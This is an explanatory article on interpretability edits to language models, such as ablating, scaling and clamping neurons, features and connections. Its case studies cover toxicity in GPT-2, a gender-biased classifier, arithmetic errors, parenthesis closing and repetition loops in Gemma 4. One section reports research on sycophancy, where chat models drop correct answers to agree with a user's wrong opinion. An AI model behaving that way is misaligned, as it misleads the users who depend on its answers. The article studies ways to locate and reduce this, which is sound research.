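In GPT-2 small, scaling did about as well as adding a learned vector at every location, both at switching the answer and at leaving other tokens alone. It also needed far fewer parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, scaling one vector per layer and token takes 912 parameters, whereas adding a vector at each of these places takes about 1.46 million. The added vectors fitted the training prompts better but lost more of their effect on new ones. However, the two tasks were artificial and used prompts of fixed length, and each scaling coefficient was tied to one token position. To handle prompts of varying length, Stoehr and colleagues had to build a second version that calculates the coefficients from the activations.

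Inversion makes a stronger assumption, that the opposite direction has the opposite meaning. One of the neurons that Arora and colleagues found in a subject-verb agreement circuit has its strongest positive activations on the English pronoun "it". Its strongest negative activations are on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Inverting this neuron in an English sentence would not add the opposite of "it", whatever that might be. It would add roughly what the neuron normally adds on Russian text. (Inverted neurons also come up below in the case of Gemma 4's repetition loops.)

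Negative activations are normal for neurons in models with gated MLPs, such as Llama. Amplifying a negative activation makes it more negative, so doubling −3 gives −6. Autoencoder and transcoder features normally can't go below zero, so a negative feature value is one the model would not have produced on its own.

Clamping holds an activation at a chosen value $q$. If a feature has direction $d$ and current activation $z$, clamping it changes the stream by

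$$(q - z)\,d$$

and leaves the rest of the stream alone, including the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. On text where the feature is silent, $z$ is 0 and the edit adds $q\,d$, which is exactly what a steering vector does. Clamping a feature to a high value therefore has much in common with steering, and it can force a concept into text where it makes no sense. A scaled feature would have stayed silent there.

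The effect can also depend heavily on the token position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". The researchers suppressed those features and activated one for "green", trying each token position separately. The edit affected the final word only when they made it at the line break.

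### Cutting one connection

A head or neuron may take part in several behaviours, and ablating it affects all of them. Cutting a connection between two components is more selective, because it stops one from influencing the other but leaves both running.

This is possible because the input to component $v$ is the sum of what all earlier components have written to the residual stream, $S_v = \sum_u z_u$. To cut the connection from $u$ to $v$, a researcher gives $v$ a modified copy of the total:

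$$S_v' = S_v - z_u + \mu_u$$

where $\mu_u$ is zero or the average output of $u$. Every other component still receives $z_u$, and $v$ still processes everything else in the stream. This removes only the direct route. If $u$ also affects some component in between, information from $u$ can still reach $v$ that way.

### Temporary and permanent edits

Researchers usually make these changes while the model is running, by overwriting some activations and leaving the weights untouched. They can therefore stop the edit at any time or restrict it to certain prompts or tokens.

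Researchers can also build some edits into the weights. Scaling a neuron by $c$ on all text is the same as multiplying its output vector $v_i$ by $c$, because $m_i(c\,v_i) = (c\,m_i)v_i$. Mean ablation and clamping turn the neuron's contribution into a fixed vector, which they can add to the layer's output. The edited model then runs at its normal speed without special software. But the edit applies to every token of every prompt, and reversing it requires the original weights. Rescaling a learned feature is harder to make permanent, because the autoencoder or transcoder has to keep running to calculate the feature's activation.

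Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) point out in *Circuit Breaking* that cutting the connection between two attention heads doesn't correspond to changing any particular weight. The second head applies the same weights to the whole residual stream, so changing them would also alter how it reads every other component's output.

In a simple enough network, cutting a connection is the same as editing a weight. Li and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 50 hidden neurons, where each connection is a single weight, and tried to make it stop recognising 3s. They had merged the ten digits into five pairs so that the search for connections to cut couldn't simply disconnect the output for "3". Using 30 images of a 3, they found 400 connections to cut out of about 38,000. Cutting them reduced accuracy on new 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, where guessing would give 20%, and accuracy on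 the other digits from 99% to 97%.

### Twelve cuts in GPT-2

Their main experiment introduced this method, which they call targeted edge ablation, to language models. The aim was to stop GPT-2 small from responding to toxic text with more of the same. They described the model as a graph of 158 nodes: the input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and the output. Each node connects to every later one, except that heads in the same layer don't feed each other, which makes 11,611 connections. (The figure of 32,491 given earlier for the same model counts three separate inputs to each head.)

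Li and colleagues then looked for a set $E$ of connections to cut that would minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G_{-E}, D_{\text{train}}) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(G_{-E}, D_{\text{toxic}}) + \lambda R(E)$$

$G_{-E}$ is the model without those connections. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the average negative log probability of the actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, in this case 10,000 samples from the web. The second rewards the model for getting worse at predicting toxic text, taken from highly toxic posts on 4chan's Politically Incorrect board. The third penalises the number of cuts.

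There are far too many possible sets to try, so Li and colleagues allowed partial cuts during the search. Each connection has a number $w$ between 0 and 1, and the receiving component gets the blend

$$w\,z_u + (1-w)\,\mu_u$$

A value of 1 leaves the connection intact and a value of 0 cuts it. Every $w$ starts at 1, and gradient descent adjusts them all together. The penalty $\lambda$ increases during training, so the search tends to find a set of connections that works and then trim it. At the end, each $w$ is rounded to 0 or 1.

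This procedure searches directly for a set of connections to cut that will stop the behaviour, without the usual step of finding a circuit first. Because it adjusts every connection at once, it may also find some of the backups that testing one component at a time misses.

The search cut 12 connections, about 0.1% of the total, when it used zeros as the replacement. A second search, which used averages and a slightly smaller $\alpha$, cut 84. An automatic classifier produced the toxicity scores below, which run from 0 to 1. The "worst prompts" are those on which the original model's text scored above 0.9.

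| Model | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Toxicity after worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

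The 12 cuts reduced average toxicity by more than a quarter and barely affected the loss on ordinary text. They also beat task arithmetic, in which researchers train a copy of the model to be toxic and subtract the resulting change in weights from the original.

Fine-tuning on the first two terms of the same objective almost eliminated toxicity. It also improved predictions on ordinary text, but after toxic text the loss rose by about 2.8, so the probability the model gave the correct next token fell by a factor of about 16 on average. The model had presumably learned to produce gibberish after toxic input. Gibberish gets a low toxicity score, so the near-zero figures exaggerate how well fine-tuning worked. Fine-tuning still suppressed toxicity far more thoroughly than cutting connections did.

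The version with 84 cuts did better than the one with 12 on all four measures. The replacement value and $\alpha$ also differed, so the number of cuts may not explain the difference. The 84-cut version's loss on ordinary text was lower than the original model's, probably because the search had optimised the mask for that kind of text.

Li and colleagues define removing a behaviour as giving the model a high loss on examples of it. Neither edit met this definition for toxic text. The 12 cuts raised the loss only from 4.954 to 5.027, and the 84 cuts lowered it to 4.895. The edited models' output was less toxic, but they could predict toxic text about as well as before. The paper reports no matched random control, so it doesn't show how much a random set of 12 cuts would have reduced toxicity. The experiment shows that a few cuts can shift a model's behaviour with few side effects, but it's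 weak evidence about how well this would work on a current model, because GPT-2 small is old and very small.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Ablation only removes information, while scaling and clamping can also strengthen a signal. Researchers have tried this on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is much larger than GPT-2 small but well behind current models.

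The six groups contain 23 neurons: six each in "capital" and "state", four in "say a capital", three in "say Austin", and two each in "Dallas" and "Texas". Some neurons don't closely match their group's label. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

Rescaling changed the top answer for every group except "state". The model may be able to get from "Dallas" and "capital" to Austin without that group, or later components may have made up for the change (self-repair). Arora and colleagues tried six coefficients between −4 and 4 and reported selected effects. Their results show that the other groups can change the answer at some strength, but not that anyone could have predicted the right strength in advance.

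A follow-up gives exact probabilities. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had software sort the neurons into 64 groups and label them. It grouped neurons by which words in the prompt drove them and which answers they promoted. It also kept neurons with opposite effects on the answer apart, since scaling them together would make their effects partly cancel. The researchers then set one group at a time to zero. Most groups made little difference, but three stood out:

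| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% |

Zeroing the first of these left the model with the state but no instruction to name its capital, so it answered "Texas". Zeroing "Dallas Texas" weakened the link to the right state. Austin was still the top answer, but the odds in its favour fell from about 28:1 to about 1.1:1. The candidate answer "Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of the state next door.

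The last group had been inhibiting the right answer, Austin. Switching it off raised the probability of Austin only slightly, but more than doubled the odds, to about 62 to 1. So ablation can also strengthen a behaviour if the component was inhibiting it.

The highest-scoring neuron in the original "say a capital" group could by itself switch most answers from the capital to the state. It is in layer 23, and its automatic description is about the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled it by coefficients from 0 to 2, and the switch presumably happened as the coefficient approached 0. They measured only answers to questions about capitals, so it is unclear whether the same edit would damage ordinary sentences about capital cities.

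Lindsey and colleagues had earlier studied nearly the same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They sorted the features into groups before testing any edits, then clamped each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" also reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" reduced "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something that wasn't a capital.

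Some of this agreement with the predicted circuit is automatic. The editing technique holds features at their chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects on other features before that layer are bound to match the prediction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the changes in the model's final answer. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Reassuringly, Arora and colleagues later found a similar circuit in a different model, using neurons instead of features.

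Lindsey and colleagues also chose which new answer the model gave. They asked the model the same question about Oakland and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas question, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the California features are inactive on the Dallas prompt, scaling alone can't turn them on, so the researchers have to supply the activations themselves. They made similar swaps with places that aren't US states, but had to inject some of those features more strongly before the answer changed. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into a circuit that was processing a state.

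## Experiments in which deactivation corrected an error

The cuts to GPT-2 made its output less toxic, but there was no right answer to compare that output with. It is easier to tell whether an edit has repaired a model on tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. In several experiments on such tasks, switching off a few components corrected wrong answers.

### A classifier that relied on gender

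In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) repaired a classifier that had learned to use the wrong cue to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every example right from gender alone, and nothing in the labels showed that this was a mistake.

The classifier was a linear output layer trained on a language model's activations. One version used Pythia-70M and the other used Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The test set contained equal numbers of biographies of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that used only gender would match the person's gender every time and get the profession right half the time. An ideal classifier would get the profession right every time and match gender half the time. The Pythia version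 matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%.

SHIFT, the repair method from Marks and colleagues, starts by finding the circuit. They scored autoencoder features by how much each contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data. They had no paired prompts, so they used integrated gradients to compare each activation with zero. This gave 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

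Next, they looked at the texts on which each feature was most active and the tokens it promoted, and decided whether it was relevant to the profession. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. Some of these promoted language associated with women in women's biographies. They set all the irrelevant features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the output layer on the same biased data with those features still switched off.

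The table gives percentages on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. The ideal score for gender is 50.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
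| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

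Ablating the gender features nearly eliminated the dependence on gender in both models. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen features changed almost nothing, so the effect depended on which features were ablated. After retraining, the classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data, even though gender and profession still coincided perfectly in the retraining data. With the gender features off, the new output layer had to rely on the remaining features.

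The ablation worked less well without retraining. The Gemma classifier lost its gender bias, but it got only 76% of professions right, and only half in its worst group. Marks and colleagues conclude that the ablation damaged Gemma's performance.

The concept bottleneck, a rival method, trains a classifier to use only the similarity between the model's internal vector and a list of named concepts. SHIFT with retraining did better than the concept bottleneck on both models. On Gemma, the concept bottleneck did much better than SHIFT without retraining, but that comparison is less fair because the concept bottleneck trains a new classifier.

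Marks and colleagues also compared their own choice of features with a choice based on the balanced data. They used that data to find the features in the circuit that contributed most to the gender bias, and ablated the same number as they had chosen themselves. This did no better on Pythia and only slightly better on Gemma, so interpreting the features worked about as well as using the labels that the method is meant to do without. But they had designed the experiment and knew that gender was the problem. Someone looking for an unknown fault would find it harder to choose the right features, especially if the misleading cue were less recognisable than gender.

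Ablating neurons worked badly here, even with help from the balanced data. On Gemma, ablating 43 neurons reduced worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues had also planned to select neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. However, Arora and colleagues called this kind of neuron a weak baseline. SHIFT might still work with the activations inside the MLP, which this experiment didn't test.

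### A user's wrong opinion

Chat models sometimes abandon a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. Researchers call this sycophancy. Like gender in the classifier, the user's suggestion is a cue that the model should ignore. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the attention heads that pass this cue on. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice science questions, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept only questions that the model got right without the sentence and wrong with it, so accuracy with the sentence started at zero.

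A head might affect the wrong answer because it carries the user's opinion, or because it retrieves whichever answer the model is about to give. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues made another version of each question that had no opinion but swapped the letters of two options. This changed the right letter, for example from D to B, so the model had to retrieve a different letter without any opinion prompting the change.

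They then took each head's output from the original run and patched it into both the run with the opinion and the run with the swapped letters. Heads that retrieve answers should matter in both runs, while heads that carry an opinion should matter only in the first. In Llama 3.1, the heads that mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion were in layers 0 to 16, and the answer became readable from layer 17 onwards. This makes it possible to remove the opinion before the model retrieves an answer.

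Setting just one of these heads to zero raised accuracy on questions that included a wrong opinion from zero to as much as 44%, and lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion by at most 6 percentage points. Removing several heads eliminated most of the sycophancy. In Mistral and Gemma 2, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

Patching had a larger effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of four heads with their values from the run without the opinion, the rate at which Llama gave in fell from 100% to 13.5%. This is impractical as a repair because it requires running the model on the same question without the opinion, and that run already gives the right answer. The result is more useful as evidence of which parts of the model carry the opinion's influence.

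For the ablations, Chen and colleagues ranked the heads by the model's accuracy after removing each one. This can inflate the result unless the final test uses new questions. The evidence that the same heads matter in other settings is stronger. In each of three other settings, eight of the ten heads with the largest patching effects were again in the top ten: when the model answered trivia questions without answer options, when the user proposed the wrong answer in a second message, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

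When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads overlapped. Several of the other heads involved encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. Switching off the heads that carry opinions would therefore probably do little to reduce this form of sycophancy.

Behavioural evidence also suggests two separate mechanisms. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every base model (one with no chat training yet) already deferred to claims in the prompt. They mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected, whereas every model with later training gave in more often. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Llama. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the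 same in the base model, but their effect was less than half as large.

The experiment's main limitation is that it tested only incorrect user opinions. Users are sometimes right when the model is wrong, and the heads that carry incorrect opinions presumably carry correct ones too. Switching off these heads might make the model ignore useful corrections, and accuracy on questions without an opinion would not reveal this side effect.

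If a user supplies a document that contradicts what the model learned in training, the answer should usually follow the document. To encourage this, *ParamMute* (2025) turns down selected MLP layers that seem central to recalling facts. However, removing this step from the complete method increased reliance on memory by only about 0.8%, so most of the method's improvement probably came from its other parts.

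### One feature in an arithmetic problem

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported preliminary work in which changing a single feature restored accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions from 48.1% to 93%.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues corrected individual steps in a model's written reasoning (*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, 2025). They replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, so that the MLPs' computation passed through learned features. For each reasoning step, they generated a graph of the features that influenced the output. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of these graphs, such as how many features were active and how strongly.

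One problem was to evaluate

$$7\times((5+9)+7)$$

The model added 5 and 9 to get 14. It then multiplied by 7 too early, which gave 98, and added 7 to reach 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication as a mistake. Zhao and colleagues traced the flag to a very active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. They went back to that step and clamped the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and multiplied by 7 to get the right answer, 147.

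They corrected another error by amplifying a feature rather than deactivating one. Asked for the value of −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model worked out that the bracket was 41 but then subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. When they amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

Both repairs are single examples, and Zhao and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. The feature in the first example is in the last layer, so no later layer can respond to it, and setting it to zero only changes the scores for the next token. The edit may just have made multiplication less likely at that point, when addition happened to be the right alternative. The repair therefore doesn't establish that the feature caused the model to get the order of operations wrong.

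The edit also has to be made at the right step, because the last step of the same problem needs a multiplication. In principle, the classifier could signal when to intervene. On arithmetic, it scored a randomly chosen wrong step above a randomly chosen right one about 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. But a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps also flagged 37% of the right ones, and only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. In 1,000 typical steps, it would catch about 11 of the 12 errors and raise about 370 false alarms. Suppressing multiplication at every flagged step could easily introduce more errors than it removed.

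The warning signs were also specific to the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57% on word problems, where chance is 50%. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a tool for studying errors, partly because drawing a graph for every step takes a lot of computation.

### Too many closing parentheses to choose from

A model can also make an error even when some of its components produce the right answer. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Failure by Interference*, using seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to close the parentheses in a line of code such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three. Their tokenisers have a separate token for each of one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has to choose the right token out of four.

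All seven models were almost perfect when the line needed one or two. When it needed four, the four GPT-2 models were always wrong, and Llama 2 was right only 1% of the time. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, also failed every time when the line needed three.

Rai and colleagues measured how much each head and neuron added directly to the logits of the four tokens. Most components that did well were reliable for only one length, but a few heads were reliable for several. One head in CodeLlama picked the right token almost every time for all four lengths, and by itself did better than the whole model, which averaged 96%.

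Many components raised the scores of right and wrong tokens at the same time. One CodeLlama neuron activated positively when the line needed four parentheses and negatively when it needed one. This helped distinguish long endings from short ones, but whenever the neuron promoted the token with four parentheses, it also promoted the token with three. Rai and colleagues concluded that the models fail because unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones.

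Rai and colleagues amplified the reliable components, although this diagnosis suggests switching off the unreliable ones. They ranked heads first by how many lengths each handled, and then by a score that rewards promoting the right token and penalises promoting wrong ones. They multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which they chose using separate development prompts. They applied this edit at every token position and used the same heads for every length.

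Amplifying ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% for both three and four parentheses, on 150 test prompts for each length. With up to 60 heads amplified, all the models reached about 100% for every length, except that GPT-2 Small still failed with four parentheses. Amplifying neurons did little, especially in the smaller models.

The test prompts differed from the training prompts only in the three-digit number. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial data may have exaggerated the benefit. A version of the method for arithmetic had mixed results. On multiplication, it raised accuracy from 14.4% to 34.7% in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 74.1% to 80.1% in Llama 3, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 17.5%.

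A further test checked for side effects using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama's score fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, a difference of one problem. Pythia's rose by one problem, and Llama 2's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. So a small edit did little harm to general coding ability, though these models were weak at programming to begin with.

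Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, a circuit discovery method that picks up indirect effects as well as direct ones. This worked about as well as their own ranking in models with more than a billion parameters, but mostly failed in smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, ten heads had already brought accuracy to about 100%, but adding five heads from the circuit that act at earlier token positions reduced it to 4%. A head can be essential to a behaviour and still be a bad choice for amplification, since an unusually strong signal may disrupt the components that depend on it.

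### Changing an output, correcting a fault and understanding a circuit

An experiment can support three claims: that an edit changed the output, that it corrected the fault, and that it did so because the researchers had understood the circuit. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers use the same ablation to diagnose the cause of a behaviour and to change it. This makes it easy to take evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

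Zhao and colleagues showed convincingly that their edits changed the model's output, which only takes a comparison with the unedited model. The edited model also gave the right answers, but two examples are too few to show that the edits fixed its tendency to get the order of operations wrong.

To show that an edit corrected a fault, researchers need to test it on new examples, check that it hasn't caused other errors and compare it with a matched random control. SHIFT comes closest to this standard. It used a balanced test set and a random control, and the retrained classifiers nearly matched the best that balanced training could achieve. But the experiment covered only two professions and two small models, and it measured classification rather than the text the edited models would write. The evidence on sycophancy is good for cases where the user's opinion is wrong, but it is incomplete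 without tests where the opinion is correct. Rai and colleagues clearly fixed the parentheses errors, but only in one artificial setting.

A successful correction doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right. In Pythia, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and amplifying either set raised accuracy with four parentheses from 83% to about 100%. Researchers who had found only one set might have taken it for the only mechanism. The result also doesn't show that unreliable components caused the errors, because strengthening the right answer could help even if the errors had another cause. A more direct test would be to turn down the unreliable components and see whether accuracy rose.

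Feature labels can also mislead. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that both seemed to be about the colour blue. Inhibiting one changed a model's answer from "blue" to "red", but inhibiting the other did not. Only the second feature's effects later in the model showed that it concerned red, green and blue as a group.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated six attention heads involved in sycophancy, separately and together, and measured how far each ablation shifted the model's output. Ablating all six together had only 17% to 24% of the summed effect of the separate ablations. The paper takes this to mean that the heads compensate for one another. But if they were backups, removing one would do little and removing all six would do a lot, so the joint effect would be *larger* than the sum. The result is much closer to what would happen if every head were necessary,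 as in an AND gate. Removing any one head would then have the full effect, and the joint effect would be a sixth of the sum, or about 17%. In that case, switching off a single head would be enough to get the full effect of deactivation.

The best evidence of understanding is a prediction that could have turned out wrong, and SHIFT provides a modest example. People predicted from a feature's meaning that removing it would reduce the gender bias, and the random control showed that removing just any feature would not have this effect. But people judged the features one at a time, so the result doesn't show how those features work together.

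Chen and colleagues tested their explanation of sycophancy further. They suspected that the opinion heads carry a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the answer itself, and a pointer should lose most of its meaning in an unrelated question. They transplanted an opinion head's output from one question into an unrelated one. This raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as transplanting the output of a head that retrieves answers.

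An edit can be useful even if nobody understands exactly why it works, but understanding it helps to predict where it will fail. For example, someone who knows that other heads are involved when a user asks "Are you sure?" can anticipate that the same ablation might fail there. They couldn't learn this from accuracy figures for stated opinions.

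## A worked case: repetition loops in Gemma 4

Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, often gets stuck repeating itself when it writes long factual lists. In one run from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), E2B, the smallest model tested, was asked to name the 88 constellations. It got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for each of the remaining 41. The researchers tried to stop these loops by permanently editing a few components in each of four models.

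*Repetition Neurons* (2024) had already identified neurons that become more active once a text starts repeating itself, and showed that deactivating them makes repeated tokens less likely. Lazaridis and colleagues went further by judging whole responses, including responses to prompts they hadn't used to choose the edit.

### The fault and the detector

The loops take two forms. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase until it runs out of tokens. In a soft loop, such as the Volans list, the numbering continues but the entries are all the same.

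An automatic detector checked for both kinds of loop. It reported a tight loop if a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeated exactly at least three times at the end of the output. It reported a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines were identical, ignoring list markers, capitalization and spacing. In a blind check of 81 outputs, human reviewers agreed with 88% of the loops it reported, and it caught 82% of the loops they found. The detector checks only for repetition, so an output that passes can still be unfinished or wrong.

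To develop the edits, Lazaridis and colleagues used eight prompts asking for lists, such as the episodes of *The Wire* or the 151 original Pokémon. They ran each prompt with eight random seeds, both with and without thinking (where the model writes out its reasoning before answering), for a total of 128 outputs per model, each up to 1,536 tokens long. E2B's loops came almost entirely from the prompt about constellations, which caused loops in seven of eight runs without thinking.

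The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which makes any token that has already appeared less likely to appear again. A strong penalty can damage text that repeats itself for good reason. With a penalty of 1.3, the E4B model corrupted at least 20 of 30 attempts at a long Rust program. For example, after using the real command `writeln!`, it switched to `writable!`, which doesn't exist. A penalty of 1.15 did no such damage on this one prompt.

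### From one looping output to a list of neurons

The search began with a single looping output from each model. The researchers set the output of each attention block or MLP to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the next repeated token changed. In its loop, E2B gave a probability of 0.99997 to repeating "Scor", the start of "Scorpius". This fell to 0.017 without the MLP in layer 13, almost to zero without the attention block in layer 14, and to 0.002 without the MLP in layer 15, while no other layer had a meaningful effect.

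They then scored every neuron $n$ in a candidate layer with a version of attribution patching that uses zero as the replacement value:

$$\text{score}(n) = -\sum_p a_{n,p}\, g_{n,p}, \qquad g_{n,p} = \frac{\partial \log P_p(t)}{\partial a_{n,p}}$$

Here $a_{n,p}$ is the neuron's activation at position $p$, and $P_p(t)$ is the probability of the loop token $t$ at that position. If the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.1, that position contributes −0.2, so switching the neuron off should make the loop token less likely. A neuron with a negative total therefore promotes the loop, and one with a positive total suppresses it.

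The 26B model routes each token through 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, so the researchers scored experts instead. Each expert's score was how often the router chose it during the loop minus how often the router chose it before the loop. The router chose three of the experts less than 6% of the time before the loop and more than 60% of the time during it. These experts are more active during the loop, but they might be responding to the repetition instead of causing it.

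These scores only produced candidates. To choose between them, Lazaridis and colleagues edited the weights, generated full responses to the eight prompts and counted the loops.

### Four models, four edits

The table shows the number of loops, out of 64, on the prompts and seeds used to choose the edits.

| Model | Selected edit | Without thinking: before | After | With thinking: before | After |
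|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Invert one neuron in layer 10 (×−0.8) and amplify one in layer 12 (×3) | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| E4B | Zero three neurons in layer 18 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 31B | Zero 1,062 neurons in layer 36 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| 26B | Mask three routed experts in layers 21 and 22 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Even the largest edit affected less than 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons. In total, the number of loops in 512 outputs fell from 51 to 6.

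The 31B edit had to be so much larger partly because different prompts led to different loops. The model tended to get stuck on the episode title "The Message" when listing *Firefly* and on "The Detail" when listing *The Wire*. Zeroing only the neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops with thinking enabled. The best version combined the top 1,000 neurons for *Firefly* with the top 100 for *The Wire*, 1,062 in all because some appeared in both lists. So there was no sign that a single set of neurons caused every loop.

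In the 26B model, zeroing 100 neurons in the MLP that every token passes through cut the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 34 percentage points, so the researchers turned to the routed experts. Masking five or ten experts worked no better than masking three.

### Why inversion worked, and why in layer 10

In E2B, zeroing the three strongest loop-promoting neurons in layer 10 reduced the number of loops from 13 to 4. The four remaining lists got stuck on different constellations. Lazaridis and colleagues infer that other neurons in the layer can keep the loop going when these three are off, much like an OR gate.

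Inverting one of the neurons, number 3513, eliminated all 13 loops. Zeroing a neuron only removes its push towards the repeated name. Multiplying its output by −1 makes it push against that name, which changes the residual stream twice as much as zeroing does and can offset what the backups add. Backups would explain why inverting one neuron did more than zeroing three, but the evidence for them is indirect.

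The one-neuron edit also lowered the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 2.6 percentage points. Inverting the neuron slightly less and amplifying a neuron in layer 12 that counteracts loops reduced the largest loss on any valid benchmark to 0.74 points.

More surprisingly, the best edit was in layer 10, although the ablation test had pointed to layers 13 to 15. The researchers found it by trying edits in every layer from 8 to 20. Zeroing loop-promoting neurons in layer 15 was worse than doing nothing, because the model just settled on a different constellation. The later layers write the repeated word once the model is already in the loop, when it is too late for an edit to break it. Researchers who edit factual knowledge have seen a similar gap between where information shows up and where an edit works.

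Zeroing neuron 3513 at the loop position changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues explain that the neuron gives a small push at each token, which adds up over hundreds of tokens. However, the push at a single token may be sizeable, because a probability close to 1 barely changes even when the odds change a lot. For example, a drop from 0.99997 to 0.99987 cuts the odds from about 33,000 to 1 to about 7,700 to 1. The push would matter most earlier in the list, while the model is still choosing between names.

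### New prompts

A search that tries many edits on the same 128 outputs will favour edits that happen to suit those outputs. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore fixed their choices before testing them on six new prompts with new seeds. Four paraphrased prompts that had caused loops, and the other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements.

On the new prompts, loops across the four models fell from 46 in 384 outputs to 12. This was a 74% reduction, compared with 88% on the original prompts, so most of the benefit carried over. The reduction came mainly from E4B and 31B. E2B had only 6 loops to remove, whereas E4B had 18.

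The single-neuron edit did much worse:

| Single-neuron edit in E2B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loops on the original prompts (of 128) | 13 | 0 |
| Loops on new prompts (of 96) | 6 | 4 |
| New-prompt outputs that ended naturally (of 96) | 90 | 81 |
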